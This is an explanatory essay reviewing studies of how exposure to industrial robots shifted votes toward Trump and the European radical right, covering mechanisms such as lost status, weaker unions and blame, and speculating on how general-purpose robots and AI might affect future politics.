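In the 2016 US presidential election, counties more exposed to industrial robots swung further toward Donald Trump. In western Europe, people whose backgrounds would once have led them to jobs that robots can do became more likely to vote for the radical right. Most estimates put the effect at roughly one to four percentage points, which is enough to matter in a close election but doesn't explain the radical right's rise. West German counties with many robots did not clearly turn right, probably because new service jobs changed the local electorate. General-purpose robots could provoke a different reaction, because voters would see the machines, and office workers might be losing work to AI at the same time.

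### The 2016 American election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared how much the Republican share of the two-party vote changed between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 American counties. The share rose by an average of 5.9 points. They calculated robot exposure for the 722 commuting zones much as Acemoglu and Restrepo did, but for 2011 to 2015, and assigned each county its zone's exposure.

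Each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with an extra 2.0-point swing to Trump. Places more exposed to robots also differed in other ways, such as having fewer graduates. Adjusting for unemployment, age, race, education, factory jobs, routine work and Chinese imports reduced the estimate to 1.2 points, and comparing only counties within the same state reduced it to 0.5.

Frey and colleagues' preferred estimate, 1.3 points, uses each zone's industry mix in 1980 as an instrument, which recent local trouble cannot have influenced. But the calculation still relies on American robot growth, so it could pick up anything else that happened to American carmakers in those years. They also tried robot growth in ten European countries, which avoids this problem. With all the adjustments in place, European growth hardly predicted American exposure, and the resulting estimate of 6.8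 points had a standard error of 5.9.

The economists then used the 1.3-point estimate to work out how the election would have gone with fewer new robots. The table gives Trump's margin in percentage points, so a minus sign means Hillary Clinton would have won the state.

| Increase in robot exposure | Michigan | Wisconsin | Pennsylvania | Trump's electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | +0.22 | +0.76 | +0.72 | 306 |
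| 10% smaller | −0.20 | +0.66 | +0.64 | 290 |
| 75% smaller | −2.92 | −0.05 | +0.15 | 280 |
| 95% smaller | −3.75 | −0.26 | −0.01 | 260 |

Clinton wins the presidency only in the last row, where she takes Pennsylvania by fewer than 1,000 votes out of about 6 million. If the effect per robot were slightly smaller, Trump would have kept Pennsylvania and the presidency. With the within-state estimate of 0.5 points, he would have kept Wisconsin too. Robots may well have helped Trump in some close states, but the claim that they decided the election depends on the estimate being almost exactly right.

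### Exposed workers in western Europe

Comparing counties does not reveal which residents changed their votes. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, used survey answers from about 98,000 voters in 14 western European countries. They avoided relying on people's current jobs, because a worker who lost a factory job to a robot and now cleans a fast-food restaurant would seem safe from automation. Instead, they estimated what work each person would probably have done in the early 1990s, before most of the robots arrived:

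exposure(i) = ΔR × Σₒ P(i,o) × a(o)

ΔR is the growth in the country's robots over the two years before an election. P(i,o) is the chance that someone of person i's age, sex, education and region worked in occupation o in the early 1990s. The score a(o) measures how easily machines can do the work of that occupation.

Suppose a man who left school early in a car-making region had a 40% chance of assembly work, which scores 0.9, and a 60% chance of other work, which scores 0.3. His weighted average score is 0.54. A graduate in the same region with only a 5% chance of assembly work would average 0.33. If the country's robots grew by 20%, multiplying each average by that growth would give exposures of 0.108 and 0.066.

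That gap is slightly less than one standard deviation. Anelli and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure increased the chance of voting for a radical-right party by 2.8 percentage points. The increase was 1.3 points when they replaced the expert scores for a(o) with workers' own views of how technology affects jobs. *Robots in Europe vote for the radical right* (2021), Bocconi University's summary of the published research, reports a 3.5-point gap in support between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure. Average support for these parties was only about 5%.

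Everybody in a country has the same ΔR in a given election, so the measure varies between voters only by age, sex, education and region, but older men with little schooling may support the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. The economists added controls for occupational class, basic values and attitudes to gay rights, which lowered the main estimate by about a quarter. When they instead used the exposure of each person's region, holding age, sex and education fixed, they found an effect of 1.4 points for one standard deviation. Official results from 83 elections gave a similar figure, 1.8 points. Excluding car workers from the survey changed little.

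The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), found that the effect also held after controlling for nativism, fear of losing status and exposure to globalization. This makes the European result hard to dismiss as a side effect of import competition or voters' existing values.

### Robots, imports and immigration in Italy

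*Globalization, robotization and electoral outcomes* (Caselli, Fracasso and Traverso, 2020) estimated the effects of robots, Chinese imports and immigration together in 684 Italian local labor markets. The table shows how a one-standard-deviation larger increase in each affected the far right's vote share, in percentage points.

| Larger increase in | 2001–2008 | 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | +1.8 | +1.6 |
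| Chinese imports | +2.5 | no clear effect |
| Immigration | +1.8 | −2.1 |

After 2008, areas of Italy with more immigration moved toward the Five Star Movement, a new protest party, by 2.0 points. Immigration had not made Italians friendlier to immigrants, but scandals had damaged the Northern League, the largest far-right party. Discontented voters' choices therefore depend on which parties are available and credible, and a forecast based only on job losses will miss this.

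Caselli and colleagues doubt their own robot estimates more than their import estimates. Italian robots went to the more dynamic areas, so the robot measure may partly reflect modern industry in general. The variation comes from only 20 industry groups, and the three with the most weight in the first period, construction, textiles and food, are not known for using many robots. When they allowed for voters being influenced by neighboring areas, the robot effect in 2001–2008 was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the effect in 2008–2013 remained.

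### Why West German counties did not turn right

Robots can also change who lives and works in a place. Schöll and Kurer (2023), in *How technological change affects regional voting patterns*, call this the compositional effect, as opposed to the direct effect on workers whom robots threaten. Suppose robots threaten 10% of a county's voters, and support for the far right among those voters rises from 10% to 20%. That adds one point to the far right's result in the county. If another 10% of voters are young people who became IT workers instead of machine operators, and 5% of them vote for the far right instead of 15%, the far right's result falls by one point, which cancels the gain.

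Schöll and Kurer followed 324 West German counties through federal, state and European elections from 1994 to 2017. Counties that adopted more robots lost factory jobs and gained more jobs outside manufacturing, as Dauth and colleagues also found. The average county's growth in robots was associated with a gain of 0.7 percentage points for the Greens and no clear change for the far right. After adjusting for investment in computers and software, Schöll and Kurer estimated that robots had close to no effect on support for any party.

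The researchers warn that these estimates are imprecise, so the data do not prove that two large effects canceled out. The period was also a poor test of far-right support. The Alternative for Germany (AfD), now the main far-right party, was founded only in 2013, so for most of those years they were measuring votes for small fringe parties.

The German and American results are compatible. Exposed German counties gained service jobs and newcomers, while exposed American places had fewer of both, so there was little to offset the reaction of the workers who lost out. Germans exposed to robots may still have turned to the radical right, even where their county as a whole did not.

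Schöll and Kurer add that without robots, many factories might have closed because they could not compete. Italo Colantone similarly says in the Bocconi summary that import competition ruined entire industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to succeed and produce income that governments could redistribute. If Michigan would have had fewer car plants without robots, Frey and colleagues' calculation overstates how many votes Trump would have lost. But if robots had mainly saved American plants, places more exposed to robots should have kept more jobs than others, and up to 2007 they lost more. Nobody can observe the election without robots, so differences between more and less exposed places are better evidence than any recalculation of the Electoral College result.

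### Lost income and lost status

Workers who lose income have a reason to vote against the government. Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less likely to have a permanent contract, and more likely to say that their household income was insufficient and to expect unemployment within a year. They were also less satisfied with the government and democracy.

Lost income does not explain why the radical right benefited. The economists cite two studies in which workers at risk of automation wanted the government to do more to reduce inequality, which should help the left. But exposure to robots lowered support for the mainstream left, and gains for left-wing parties that opposed free trade were too small to distinguish from zero. Anelli and colleagues suggest that voters no longer believed promises of redistribution, because governments were short of money and left-wing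 parties had moved toward the center.

Loss of status fits the direction of the vote better. IFOW's *The declining middle* summarizes research in which Thomas Kurer followed routine workers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. He attributes their support for the populist right to a fear of losing their place in society, not to actual hardship. Anelli and colleagues also cite evidence that less educated men saw their social standing fall between the late 1980s and 2014, and that people who rate their own standing as low are more likely to support the radical right.

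This mechanism can affect people who never lose a job. A young man who expected to work at the car plant like his father but becomes a security guard may earn enough to live on and still feel he has lost status. The evidence is less firm than for income, because politics can also affect how people see their own status. Someone who often hears a politician say the country has abandoned people like him may begin to rate his status lower.

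### Weaker unions

Unions traditionally gave workers a reason to see job losses as a dispute with employers, and linked workers to left-wing parties. According to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Piero Stanig suspected that union decline partly explained why economic distress helped the right, so he and his colleagues set out to collect better data on union membership.

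In *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) estimated union membership by region and industry in 15 countries from 2002 to 2018. They used survey answers to predict how likely each type of person was to belong to a union, then census data to count the people of each type in each region. A one-standard-deviation rise in robot exposure lowered regional membership by about a third of a standard deviation, because jobs moved to industries with few unions.

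Balcázar found that one more robot per thousand workers also made members of the US Congress two percentage points less likely to vote in unions' interests. This happened as unions lost members, did less organizing and gave less to campaigns.

It is harder to establish that weaker unions led to more radical-right votes. Agnolin and colleagues rely on earlier research, including findings that weaker unions reduced turnout and the Democratic vote in the United States, and that workers in large plants, which tend to be more unionized, are less likely to support the radical right. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but none measures how much of robots' effect on votes came from weaker unions.

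### Blame on trade and immigration

Trump hardly mentioned technology in 2016, but he promised to bring back mining and factory jobs, many of which machines had taken. Many voters knew that machines were replacing workers. In a 2014 survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 35% of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work gave technology replacing jobs as a reason, and 32% gave jobs going overseas. In 2017, 58% of Americans wanted a limit on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper.

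Even people who know that machines take jobs may favor remedies aimed at foreigners. Anelli and colleagues cite research in which people responded to job losses by supporting limits on trade, even when technology had caused the losses. They also describe an experiment in which people choosing whom to lay off picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring.

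Industrial robots may also have been too remote for people to connect them with their own prospects. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, a study of Norwegian workers, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure raised the probability of fearing replacement by a machine by only 2.6%. A party that blames imports or immigrants gives voters something visible to blame, and radical-right parties generally had a policy to match. Some also proposed taxing firms that use robots, so their voters could blame both foreigners and machines.

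### Withdrawal from politics

Workers can also stop voting. Anelli and colleagues found that people exposed to robots had less confidence in their ability to influence politics. In Italy, a one-standard-deviation larger increase in robots lowered turnout by 0.4 points between 2008 and 2013, but had no effect between 2001 and 2008. Not voting seems to be a smaller response than switching parties in the places and years researchers have examined.

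When some of a party's supporters stay home, the other party's share of the vote rises even if nobody changes their mind. If a town has 500 Republican and 500 Democratic voters, and 40 of the Democrats stay home at the next election, the Republican share rises from 50% to 52.1%. Frey and colleagues measured shares of the two-party vote, so their results could include both voters who switched parties and former Democratic voters who stayed home. The distinction matters to a party deciding whether to change its policies or to get its old supporters to the polls.

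### What general-purpose robots might change

Concentrated losses helped make people in some places feel forgotten. If general-purpose robots spread across warehouses, shops and hospitals nearly everywhere, fewer towns would fall far behind, and the sense of regional decline should weaken. The total political reaction could still be larger, because more people would be exposed. A widely spread reaction can also change as many seats as a concentrated one. Under proportional representation, a party that gains one point everywhere wins about as many seats as one that gains ten points in a tenth of the country.

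The status mechanism may be weaker for many of the new jobs at risk. A person who loses a well-paid job at a car plant usually loses more status than someone who loses a job packing boxes. If Kurer is right that status drives the turn to the populist right, displaced packers might be more inclined not to vote than to vote for it. The union mechanism may be weaker too, because these workplaces have few union members to lose. But those workers would have no union to take up their case, which leaves more room for a party that offers to do so.

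Blame is the mechanism most likely to change, because general-purpose robots would be more visible. Industrial robots work behind fences in factories that most voters never enter, while a humanoid stocking shelves would work where customers could see it. History suggests that workers can turn on machines they see taking over their trade. Frey and colleagues cite the Lancashire riots of 1779 and the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811–1813. Most of those workers could not vote, so attacking machines was one of the few ways they could protest.

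Even if robots are visible, voters might still blame foreigners. Chinese companies make nearly all of the humanoids now on sale, and American regulators have already stopped approving new foreign models of mobile robots. A nationalist party could campaign against Chinese machines more easily than against robots in general. That argument would be harder to make if rich countries built more robots at home.

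Office workers could join manual workers in opposing automation, since language models threaten many jobs that robots do not. In Schöll and Kurer's data on German counties, investment in computers and software replaced routine office jobs but also brought skilled jobs whose holders leaned left. The Greens and the Left party gained, while conservatives and the far right lost. If AI took over many of those skilled jobs too, there would be fewer new left-leaning voters to offset a swing to the right among angry displaced workers.

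Workers threatened by the same technology will not necessarily vote for the same party. A warehouse worker and a junior accountant might both want limits on machines but disagree about immigration. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (2024) examines the party preferences of educated workers whom technology threatens. It separates the radical left from the mainstream left, which is useful because insecure graduates could abandon the mainstream parties without joining manual workers on the right. Politicians are already taking positions, and *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) traces the emerging politics of AI and work across 33 parliaments. If a large party makes machines its main issue, it could unite voters whom immigration and trade divide.

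### Election evidence that would distinguish the cases

Few humanoids do ordinary jobs yet, so past elections can't show how they affect voting. Once a large employer puts robots into its warehouses or stores, researchers could compare voting around the early sites with voting around sites that get them later. They should measure each party's votes as a share of all adults, not only of those who voted. If robots reduce the left's share and leave the right's unchanged, abstention is the main response. If the right's share rises by as much as the left's falls, it is more likely that voters switched parties.

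Comparisons between places cannot distinguish workers who changed their minds from newcomers with different views, so surveys would have to follow the same people, including those who move away. Interviews before and after robots arrive at a workplace should ask about pay, expected promotion, social standing and whom people blame. If support for the radical right rises among people whose pay holds up but whose prospects worsen, that would be evidence that status matters more than income. *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support*, a study of 11 western European countries, uses a method that separates the effect of having a low-status job from that of having a lower status than one's parents. The same method would work for people who lose jobs to general-purpose robots.

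If seeing robots shifts voters' blame from immigrants to machines, parties that campaign on limiting or taxing machines should gain more near the early sites than parties that campaign mainly against immigration. If anti-immigration parties gain just as much, the messages of the available parties probably matter more than what voters see. For office workers, the test is whether people exposed to AI move to the same party as people exposed to robots in the same election. If those exposed to AI move left and those exposed to robots move right, the opposition to automation will have split even though both groups face the same problem.
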